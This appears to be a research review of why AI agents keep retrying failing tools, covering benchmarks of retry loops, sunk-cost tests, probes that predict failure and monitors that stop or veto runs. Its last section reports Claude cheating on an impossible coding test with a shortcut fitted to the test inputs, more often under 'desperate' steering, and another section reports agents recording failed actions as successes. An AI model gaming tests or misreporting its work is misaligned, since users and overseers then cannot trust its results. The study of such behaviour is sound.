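The researchers lost most of Sonnet 5's judgments and didn't ask it to estimate its odds of success, so nobody can tell whether it stopped because its estimate had fallen. The study used two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, only to label text, so the results don't show how the strongest models behave when a tool fails.

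### Why confidence works in single questions

Models do seem to act on their confidence when they can decline a single question. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o declined 57% of the multiple-choice questions. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, and the question's difficulty made little difference once the researchers accounted for confidence.

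Researchers tested whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer by using *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. They recorded the activity of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 where the preference was weak. Adding the difference between the two to its activity on new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made it less confident. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest subtraction and 7.0% at the strongest addition.

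The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. This split is less informative than it looks because their measure of confidence included the probability the model gave to declining, which nearly determines whether it declines. The steering may therefore have changed the choice directly rather than through confidence.

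Even so, confidence tracked the decision much better here than in the search experiment. One difference is that the prompt here listed declining as an option and encouraged it ("It's better to be safe than sorry"), while the basic search prompt never suggested giving up on the tool.

Low confidence is a reason not to answer a multiple-choice question, but in the search task an agent with low confidence has to answer once the source has failed, because a guess is the best it can do. A search agent that refuses to answer below 77% confidence will never offer a guess with a 15% or 40% chance of being right, and it will search until its actions run out. Declining to answer when confidence is low, as in a multiple-choice test, could therefore cause the endless searching.

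Some of the results fit this explanation. The Qwen3 models readily left the failing tool when they could search elsewhere instead of guessing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once it was told that a missing answer scored no better than a wrong one. Llama's results don't fit, because it kept using the broken search even when a backup was available.

The search task also requires more calculation than declining a question, for which a model compares one estimate with one cut-off. A model deciding whether to leave a failing source has to compare two estimates and revise both after every result, which Kumaran and colleagues didn't test.

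### Stopping in other benchmarks

Agents stop more readily when a tool fails openly and refusing is an acceptable answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. In each pair, one version was possible and the other had a flaw, such as a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask for help. When a tool was broken, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 96% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped 31% of the time. These rates count only the pairs whose possible version the model completed.

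Those tools always return the same output for the same input, so repeating a failed call could never help. Liu and colleagues studied three kinds of flaw that appear only during the work: broken tools, conflicting evidence and newly discovered risks. Agents that stopped correctly made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further calls after first encountering the flaw. In 74% of the runs where the agent failed to stop, it had seen the flaw and carried on.

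Agents that carried on in this benchmark usually completed the task anyway, for example by writing a report from contradictory records. Only 77 of nearly 9,000 runs ended because the agent reached its turn limit. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that agents ignore problems they have seen, but little evidence about how many failures an agent will tolerate.

*Agentic Abstention* (2026) comes closer to that question. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the benchmark makes some shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks impossible and measures how quickly agents stop. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it uses a fixed search budget, which can make agents stop at the deadline regardless of the evidence.

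Models' tool use can also differ from their stated judgment when nothing has failed. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, then recorded which ones they used. On tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 correctly answered that none was needed but called one anyway 39% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did so 42% of the time. The unnecessary calls may just be caution, and the test involves no repeated failure, but a model that calls tools it has judged unnecessary will probably also be slow to stop using one that keeps failing.

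*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counted a tool as necessary when a model could not solve the problem without it. Four models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions. In some of these cases the model misjudged its own ability, and in others it judged correctly but didn't act on that judgment.

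### Poor odds or failure to act

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents noticed nearly all of the useless results, so failure to notice them explains almost none of the continued searching. The agents kept searching partly because they estimated their odds of success poorly and partly because they didn't act on their estimates. How much each cause contributed differed from model to model.

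Qwen2.5-7B mainly failed to act on its own stated odds. They favoured answering most of the time, but it usually searched again. More accurate odds wouldn't have fixed this, because the model already overestimated how likely its guesses were to be right, so correcting them would have given it less reason to stop searching.

Llama's inaccurate odds could explain most of its individual decisions to continue, since it wrongly rated searching above answering at most points. But correcting those odds would probably not have been enough to change its behaviour, because it answered at only 5% of the points where it rated answering above searching, and it rarely switched to a backup that it had instructions to use.

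Qwen3-8B is the agent most likely to have kept searching because it misjudged its odds of success. It overestimated its chances with the failing source, and it switched tools quickly when it had an alternative. However, when it was given permission to guess, it answered before any useful evidence could arrive, so its estimates can't be the only reason it kept searching.

All of this rests on odds that three small models stated when asked, and a model's internal estimate may be better than the one it reports. There are no stated odds for the Claude models. A more direct test would give agents the ideal observer's odds after every result. If an agent then stopped at the right time, it must have been searching too long because it estimated the odds poorly. If it still carried on, it must have been failing to act on the odds.

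## Retry loops in benchmarks and deployed systems

In the failing-source experiment, the researchers knew which results were useless. Logs of ordinary agent work have no labels for useless results, so researchers usually look for repeated actions instead. The number of loops they find depends on what they count as a repetition.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed open models on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench. They counted a loop whenever an agent called the same tool with identical arguments at least three turns in a row. They also counted runs in which the agent's reasoning overlapped by more than 75% with its reasoning in the previous turn.

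| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same call three times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with nearly the same reasoning twice in a row | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed Cybench runs that used up their token limit | 81% | 19% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |

Model E got stuck a little over twice as often as Model F by the first count and 15 times as often by the second.

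Counting identical calls misses an agent that changes one file name after each failure, and it can also flag useful work. In one of the loops, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a running program three times. If the program was a game with a map, three moves north could have been progress. An agent that checks three times whether a long job has finished would also count as looping.

In one of Model E's loops, it wrote "I am giving up" in turns 71 and 72 and tried to call the tool that ends the run, but the run continued, perhaps because the call was malformed. Optimism did not cause this loop, so more accurate odds would not have ended it.

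Runs with many repeated calls rarely succeeded, but that doesn't show that the repetition caused the failures, because hard tasks produce more repetition and more failures. Giving Model E twice as many tokens barely raised its success rate on Cybench. Raising its temperature setting from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes output more random, increased its distinct tool calls on Intercode by 142% but lowered its average score by 39%.

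Some of the repeated failures came from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. One prompt gave a file the wrong name, which made 4 of 10 attempts fail. Some of Model F's decisions to give up may therefore have been sensible.

### Agents placed in a repetitive history

An agent might repeat a failed action simply because its context already contains several copies of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested how models respond to such a context. They took agent runs from benchmarks of web browsing, office software and software repair, froze them at points where the history contained repeated actions, and asked 13 models for the next action. A model should notice the repetition and try something else. In a second set of histories, earlier actions had produced explicit error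 messages.

A judge model rated each action as faithful to the context, incomplete, or unfaithful. The table gives the share of unfaithful actions for seven of the models.

| | After repeated actions | After explicit errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 18.5% |
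| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model (incomplete test) | 21.3% | 7.0% |

Ten of the 13 models did better when the history contained explicit errors, so a clear failure message seems to help. Small differences mean little, though, because the judge agreed with human ratings only 76% of the time.

A single next action also can't show how long a loop would last. If an agent had a 35% chance of repeating itself at every step, only about 4% of runs would continue the loop for three more steps. If each repetition made the next one more likely, the figure would be higher.

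Newer models have replaced all of these, but some later ones also repeat failed actions. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had models play a potion-brewing game. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe worked. The correct recipes never change, so a failed recipe will not work later, and no potion has more than 24 possible recipes.

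In at least half of its 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 144 tries to brew a potion. It usually stayed with one potion throughout, so most of its tries must have repeated recipes it had already seen fail. When the researchers reworded the game to be about acrobatic moves instead of potions but kept the same rules, Claude's average success rate rose from 7% to 45%.

GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat goals and actions whether or not they had worked, while GPT-5 mostly repeated those that had succeeded. But GPT-5.4 played through a web page and GPT-5 through text, so GPT-5.4 may have had more trouble reading the results.

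### Twelve ways to block a repair

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that measures what coding agents do after they see that something is blocking them. It starts with 102 repair tasks that agents could solve and adds one of twelve blocking faults to the environment.

| Effect of the blocker | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
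| Only outside help can restore progress | 6 | The agent can't write to the source folder | Stop and report the problem |
| The agent can edit but can't test | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| The fault clears by itself | 2 | The sandbox (the agent's isolated computer) rejects two calls and then recovers | Retry |
| There is nothing to repair | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report this |

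Eight models worked on these tasks with a budget of 80 steps, producing 19,371 trajectories. The researchers ran nearly every combination of model, task and blocker twice, once with basic tools and once with an added tool for requesting help.

In each trajectory, a program marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to identify the blocker. For a locked source folder, the agent had to see a refused write, and then either see that the administrator account owned the folder or fail to change its permissions. For a dead sandbox, it had to see three failed calls in a row, because the temporary fault gives the same error twice before clearing. By the marked step, the agent had the evidence in its context but may not have drawn the right conclusion from it.

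With the basic tools, 98.6% of the runs with blockers that needed outside help reached the marked step. They reached it after 7.5 steps on average, so they usually had plenty of budget left. But 33.5% of all runs with these blockers used their whole budget, compared with 1.5% of runs without a fault. The agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work and stating that they hadn't verified it.

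| | Repairs solved without a fault | Calls after the marked step | Runs that hit the limit | Runs that hit the limit with the help tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |
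| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% |

Four models account for nearly all the runs that used up their step budget. Coding ability doesn't explain which ones, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many ordinary tasks as the GPT-5.6 models, and the two models weakest at coding almost never ran out of steps.

Many of these runs would not have counted as loops in the joint testing exercise. When the sandbox failed permanently early in the run, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74 calls after the marked step and Kimi K2.5 averaged 71. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 79% of Kimi's calls but 6% of Haiku's, so a detector that looks for identical calls would flag Kimi's runs and miss most of Haiku's calls.

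Some agents also kept going when no action was failing. When the bug was already gone, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit in 55% of runs and Kimi in 42%. The help tool made little difference overall.

An agent can sometimes still solve a task after reaching the marked step. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a missing software package counted as a blocker that needed outside help, yet the agent solved at least 46 of 100 such tasks without help. It could still edit the code, and a repair can be correct even if the agent can't run it. With the other five blockers in this group, the agent solved nothing until a script restored the environment. Missing packages account for only 6% of the main experiment's runs with these blockers, so the main result hardly depends on them.

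### What changed when agents could ask for help

The added tool sent a request for help to a person and ended the run. The researchers also instructed the agents to use it for lasting infrastructure problems that they couldn't fix. In pairs of runs that both reached the marked step, the share that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7% with the tool, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Undesired workarounds after the marked step also became rarer.

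The evidence appeared at almost the same point in both conditions, after an average of 7.51 steps without the tool and 7.52 with it, so the agents did not need more evidence to stop sooner. This suggests a failure of control rather than monitoring. However, the agents also read in the instruction that there are some faults they can't fix, which could have lowered their estimates of success. Chen and colleagues measured the agents' actions and reports but not their stated odds, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking forked copies of the agents for their odds in both conditions could separate them.

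The tool also led agents to give up too early in a few runs. In 10 of 816 runs with the temporary sandbox fault, the agent asked for help without repairing anything, although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%, though this drop was not significant under the study's strict test.

Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 20% of the runs that needed it. For this model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness and tested it on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the log contained a combination of failures that suggested the agent needed help, the monitor listed them in a reminder and supplied a partly completed help request. The agent could still decide whether to continue.

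| Blocker | Requests for help without reminders | Requests for help with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Source folder locked against writing | 4 of 102 | 79 of 102 |
| Source folder unreadable | 12 of 102 | 51 of 102 |
| Read-only disk | 2 of 102 | 14 of 102 |
| Full disk | 3 of 102 | 14 of 102 |
| Dead sandbox (no reminders sent) | 62 of 102 | 59 of 102 |

The last row, for a dead sandbox, serves as a check because the monitor sent no reminders about that blocker. The number of requests there barely changed. A script answered the agent's requests by restoring the environment. Across all five blockers, the share of tasks that the agent solved after such a restoration rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

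The reminder included only failures that were already in the agent's context, so Qwen had either not connected them or not treated them as a reason to ask for help. The partly completed request may also have contributed, because it made asking easier. The experiment didn't test the reminder without it. In the failing-source experiment, a running count of useless results helped much less, but those agents had to guess an answer rather than hand over the task.

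### Sunk costs

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent a lot on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, or the sunk cost fallacy. An agent with the same tendency could keep retrying even if it had correctly lowered its estimate of the odds of success.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used a classic investment exercise to test whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep funding a failing choice. The model put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. After poor results, it gave the failing division an average of $4.7 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.2 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

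The model also advised an executive on the second investment. After poor results, it supported none of 500 plans to put more money into the same division. But it supported only 13% of the plans to move the money elsewhere, so it may have been rejecting most plans of any kind.

Escalation was much more common in two other versions. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, 99.2% of their decisions counted as escalation, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say. These figures should be read with caution because the published group averages imply that 73% of the money went to one division overall, while the paper reports 49%.

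In the other version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of the money. The character also owned stock options tied to the division, which were a reason to support it regardless of past spending.

All these investments were hypothetical, and o4-mini is an old model. Molinaro and colleagues tested several models in a game where they could see their progress build up. Players filled a net with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched to another kind. The number of animals on offer kept changing, so switching was often the better choice. The researchers measured how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay, which is zero for an ideal player.

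| | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each of those, so it had no meaningful score. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more.

Some models stay with a goal for too long in the game, but past effort may not be the reason. A player that repeats its last choice would behave in much the same way. To isolate sunk cost, a researcher would have to vary how much effort an agent has already put in while holding its remaining prospects fixed. The game also involves little failure, because a player that stays with one animal will eventually fill the net.

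### Rewards and copying

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks, but they didn't test this explanation. It is plausible because such training can make persistence the best policy even for an agent that estimates its odds accurately. Suppose training gives 1 point for a repair that passes its tests and 0 for any other ending, and doesn't penalize extra steps. Stopping earns 0, while continuing earns an average equal to the chance of success, so the agent maximizes its expected score by using its whole budget, even if that chance is only 0.1%.

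A small penalty per step would change this. If the penalty were 0.001 points and the agent expected to use all 70 of its remaining steps, continuing would be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 7%.

Rewards for completion can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI presumably trains its GPT-5.6 models to complete tasks too, yet they never exhausted their budgets on the blockers that needed outside help. Comparing one model before and after this kind of training would be a better test.

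Models may get stuck in some of these loops because they copy from their context. This could explain why Kimi K2.5 mostly repeated the same calls after the sandbox died, and why the older coding models did better after Adnan and Kuhn cleared their conversations. But 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's calls in the same situation as Kimi's were new, so copying doesn't fit its behavior.

The potion game gives some evidence against copying. Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history from the whole game to as few as 12 rounds, and the models' choice of goals barely changed. So the repetition didn't require copying from a long history. But 12 nearly identical rounds may be enough for a model to copy.

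### Loops written into the program

In some loops, ordinary program code decides whether to try again, so the model's estimate of its odds doesn't matter. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Seventeen were retry paths, in which a failure leads to another attempt. Another 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit.

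LiteRAG requests a plan from a model. If it can't parse the reply, it discards the error and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. When 90% of replies are usable, this takes an average of 1.1 calls. But if a request always produces an unusable reply, the program never stops. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again.

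These programs would make the next call even if the model rated its chance of success at zero. The remedy is a limit in the code, which the main agent frameworks already provide, but developers sometimes leave it out or apply it to the wrong part of the program.

Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop of this kind. That figure doesn't measure how often deployed agents get stuck, because Hou and colleagues examined the code without running it. They also left out agents that make no progress but eventually reach a limit, as the agents in ImpasseBench did. A limit keeps a loop from running forever, but the agent can still stop too late. When Kimi and Haiku hit ImpasseBench's 80-step limit, they had usually seen enough evidence to stop about 70 steps earlier.

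### Testing whether bad odds lead to loops

The studies of loops report agents' actions but not the agents' estimates of their odds of success. To show that poorly revised odds predict loops, researchers would need the agent's stated odds, its true chance of success and its later actions, all from the same runs.

A simple correlation between retry loops and errors in agents' estimated odds of success would be misleading. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on every task, whatever happens.

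| | True chance | Stated odds | Error | Runs that enter a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 5% |
| Hard bugs | 5% | 80% | 75 points | 50% |

The error in the agent's odds predicts retry loops well, but only because both increase with task difficulty. The odds never change from task to task, so they can't explain why the agent loops on some tasks and not others.

A fair comparison would use runs with the same true chance of success and the same number of failures. If the true chance is 5%, agents that estimate it at 80% should enter loops more often than agents that estimate it at 10%. Researchers would have to ask agents for their estimates before the loop begins, because an agent already repeating its actions may also repeat its earlier estimates.

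Even then, something else could cause both the high estimate and the loop. Researchers could find out whether the estimate affects looping by telling a random half of the agents their true chance of success, much as in the test suggested for the failing search tool.

ImpasseBench's sandbox faults would suit such a study because a third failed call rules out the temporary fault, so an agent that knows about both faults should sharply lower its odds of success. Researchers could tell the agents about both faults, ask forked copies for their odds just before and just after the third failure, and check whether the agents whose odds barely fell are the ones that keep calling the broken sandbox.

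## Better estimates from hidden states and from training

An agent that states inaccurate odds may lack the information it needs for better ones, or the model may have that information but leave it out of its answer. Researchers can check which is true by looking at the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. In Laguna-XS.2, an open model with 40 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers.

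A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers record hidden states from runs whose outcomes they know, find the weights that best separate successes from failures, and test the formula on tasks they held back. They don't have to question the agent, so the probe doesn't change its run. If a probe predicts well, the hidden states contain information about success that is easy to extract. That doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the weights come from the researchers' labels.

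### Stopping runs in the first few rounds

Probes can sometimes predict failure almost as soon as a run begins. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted them to three small models in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game about making items from recipes. In TextCraft, AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.86 after one action. In WebShop, AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. A predictor that used outward signs, such as output length, token probabilities and the number of error messages, was barely better than guessing in the first round. Adding those signs to the probe didn't improve it.

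Ruan and colleagues used the probes to build an *abort cascade*. After each of the first six rounds, a gate ends the run if the probe's failure score is above a threshold. The user chooses the *recall*, the share of eventual successes to keep. A successful run has to pass every gate, so the gates can't be set one at a time. If two gates each let through 98% of successes, together they let through 98% if they block the same successful runs, but only 96% if they block different ones. The researchers therefore tried 46,656 combinations of settings and kept the one that saved the most tokens on a separate set of tasks while exceeding the target recall by 2 points.

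| Generated tokens saved | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall | Best single gate, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |

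In the best case, the agent generates 39.8% of the tokens and keeps 90% of its successes, so each success takes 56% fewer tokens. In the worst of the six cases, each success takes 16% fewer. These figures come from recorded runs, and the researchers didn't measure time or money.

The cascade can also come with a formal guarantee on its recall. The researchers fix all its settings, then apply it to a fresh sample that contains n successful runs. If the true recall were r, all n would survive with probability rⁿ. So if all n do survive and rⁿ is 5% or less, the result supports a recall of at least r with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 90% recall at this confidence takes at least 29 successful runs, 98% takes 149, and 99% takes 299.

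Those minimums apply to a cascade that makes no mistakes in the sample. With 114 successful runs, a 90% guarantee allows at most five wrong stops. A cascade with a true recall of 92% would wrongly stop about nine and pass only one time in ten. The savings in the table rely on the 2-point margin instead of this guarantee, though average recall stayed within 2.4 points of its target. Both the margin and the guarantee would need recalibrating if the agent or the mix of tasks changed.

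The cascade was weakest on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. With Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC was still 0.76, but the cascade saved only 1% to 4% of tokens. The model succeeded so rarely that there were few successes for calibrating the gates, so they let nearly every run continue. Agents that usually fail could save the most tokens by stopping early, but it is hardest to calibrate a safe stopping point for them because they succeed so rarely.

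### Hard tasks and failing runs

Like stated odds, a probe can get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes also detect when a run is going wrong, using tasks that agents had tried several times. In one of its sets of runs, only 0.07% of the comparisons between a success and a failure came from the same task, so the overall AUROC depended almost entirely on differences between tasks.

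The researchers fitted probes to Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B, which had each tried 500 repairs ten times. When comparing runs of the same task at points up to the tenth turn, the probes were no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.51 for both models. A formula based only on the length of the run so far beat Laguna's best probe across tasks, but was also no better than guessing within a task. Laguna's sample was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55.

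These probes don't show what happens after a long string of failures, because they stop at turn ten. To save memory, the researchers also left out runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which removed 61 of the 203 tasks on which Laguna both succeeded and failed. Their predictors based on the text of the run sometimes improved in later turns. For three Llama 3 models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, and was 0.65 among runs that reached 20. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder 480B, it was still 0.50 after 20 turns. In another benchmark with 17 models, the weakest model's failures were much easier to predict (0.83) than those of the two strongest (0.44 and 0.49).

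Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that placing checkpoints at a set fraction of each run, as several studies of stated odds do, inflates the results. One predictor scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of evidence. The position of the quarter mark depends on the run's final length, so using it gives the predictor information about that length, which helps predict the outcome.

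Ruan and colleagues tested the abort cascade's probes on tasks left out of the fitting, so the probes couldn't memorize individual tasks, but they could still learn what hard tasks have in common. The token savings are the same whether a probe detects a bad run or a hard task, since stopping every run of a hopeless task saves tokens too. A fresh start is worth trying if the probe detects a bad run, but if it detects a hard task, a fresh run will probably be stopped at the same gate. In that case, the runs that would have succeeded if they hadn't been stopped will mostly be rare successes on hard tasks.

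Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to test whether early stopping helps solve more tasks within a fixed token budget. Trying the tasks with the best prospects first solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in turn. Adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns brought no further improvement, presumably because this ordering already put off hard tasks, which left little to gain from abandoning them early. They estimate that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to help with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million.

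Successes and failures on the same task can be easy to separate with enough examples. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, collected 50 runs per task from three models doing customer service, tool-use and medical tasks. They used a separate text model, instead of the agent's hidden states, to turn each action and result into a list of numbers. The best simple classifiers, trained on about 33 labelled runs of a task, separated successes from failures in its other runs with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95. Including the agent's written reasoning gave no useful improvement.

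That result is consistent with the probes' failure within tasks, because the classifiers had examples of success and failure on the same task, and those scores are for whole runs. The method suits training, in which agents repeat tasks many times, but an agent facing a new bug has no such examples for that bug. Gill and colleagues used a version of the method to end training runs early and cut the computation by up to 47%.

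### Failed steps that the output misses

An agent can lower its odds after a failed step only if it notices the failure. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied small decision models, which choose for an agent among fixed options such as stopping or continuing. In their test cases, an action had no effect and the screen or page showed this, but the agent's own record listed the action as successful. The models still declared the task finished, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases.

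Probes detected whether the step had worked, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 1.00. The perfect scores came from ALFWorld and WebShop, where failures always left the same telltale words and a simple text-only classifier also scored 1.00. Phone tasks were a harder test because the failure showed only in long descriptions of the screen. The text classifier scored 0.59 on these tasks, and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. The next table covers only the phone cases whose record included a claim of success, so that claim could not distinguish successes from failures.

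| AUROC for whether the step worked | Model's own output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The probes worked best a little past the middle layers. The researchers copied internal activity between matched cases and found that the record influenced the decision more than the screen did in the last layers. So the evidence of failure was present in the hidden states, but the record mostly determined the output.

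Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then used a middle-layer probe to veto decisions that assumed a failed step had worked. When they made actions fail silently, the veto raised task success by 18.7 points in ALFWorld, 5.0 in WebShop and 5.1 in a phone simulator. It outperformed equally frequent random vetoes in WebShop and the simulator but not in ALFWorld, where much of the gain may have come from blocking more decisions of any kind. They also had to fit the probe to cases from the agent it would monitor.

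A record can be false without anyone planting errors in it. When a language model summarized 200 phone actions that had done nothing, it reported success for 39% of them, even though it was shown the unchanged screen. At that rate, an agent that had failed silently five times would record about two of those failures as successes, and its estimated odds of success would be too high even if it updated perfectly on that record.

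### Action values that don't decide the action

A model can also contain information about which action is better and still choose the worse one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a five-by-five grid. The agent sees only the cells next to it and has 24 moves to reach a goal. They trained probes to predict the value of each move, measured by the shortest remaining path on the map revealed so far. In WebShop, the probes predicted which of two products would lead to a better purchase, judged by 40 continuations from each.

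| | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 81.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 32.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 36.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 29.4% |

The first two columns are shares of the decisions tested. A loop here means switching back and forth between the same two actions. On the grid, the model with the largest mismatch between probe and choice looped the most, but in WebShop it looped the least, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the loops.

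The comparison also favors the probe because the researchers fitted it to the right answers. The hidden states also contain the map, so a probe might work out a value that the model never uses. Changing the hidden states is a better way to test whether the model uses that value. When Luo and colleagues shifted them along the probe's direction, the models' choices changed little and inconsistently. A second direction, learned from differences in hidden states between better and worse actions, shifted choices more reliably. A controller that combined this direction with the probe raised Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop score from 0.358 to 0.452.

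These probes rank possible next actions but don't estimate the chance of finishing the task, so an agent could rank its options perfectly and still be far too optimistic about all of them.

### Desperation after failed tests

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have measured an internal signal that rises with repeated failure. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. They averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction, or vector, for each emotion, and they could then measure how strongly Claude's hidden states pointed along it during other work.

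In one coding task, Claude had to write a function that summed 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in sum function took about five times as long. The "desperate" vector was low during Claude's first attempt and rose after each failed test. It rose further when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers like the test inputs, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

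The researchers also changed the signal directly on seven such impossible tasks. The agent cheated about 5% of the time when they pushed its hidden states away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they pushed toward it. For "calm", the rate was about 65% when they pushed away and about 10% when they pushed toward it. Some transcripts with added desperation contained no emotional language, so reading the agent's text might not have revealed the change.

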